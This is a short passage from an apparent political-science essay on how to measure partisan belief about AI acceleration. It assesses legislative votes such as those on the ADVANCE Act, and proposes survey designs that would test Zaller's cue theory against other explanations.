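Votes need the most careful reading, because a legislator can believe that AI is accelerating and still oppose a particular bill. Votes on the ADVANCE Act and on food labels were also poor evidence of beliefs about safety. A vote on requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI would be better evidence of beliefs about acceleration than a vote on data centres or electricity prices.

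Surveys could give the most direct evidence if they asked about acceleration separately from danger and regulation, and put the same questions to the same people before and after party leaders took clear positions. A gap between the parties that appeared first among the politically attentive would fit Zaller's account of cues, but attentive people might also have seen sooner what their own values implied. Cues would be the better explanation if the gap opened soon after a presidential veto or a nominee's speech, and if people changed their beliefs without changing party. To show that the politics had become fixed, the gap would also have to last through a change of president. Otherwise acceleration would resemble the federal deficit, which has worried whichever party was out of power.
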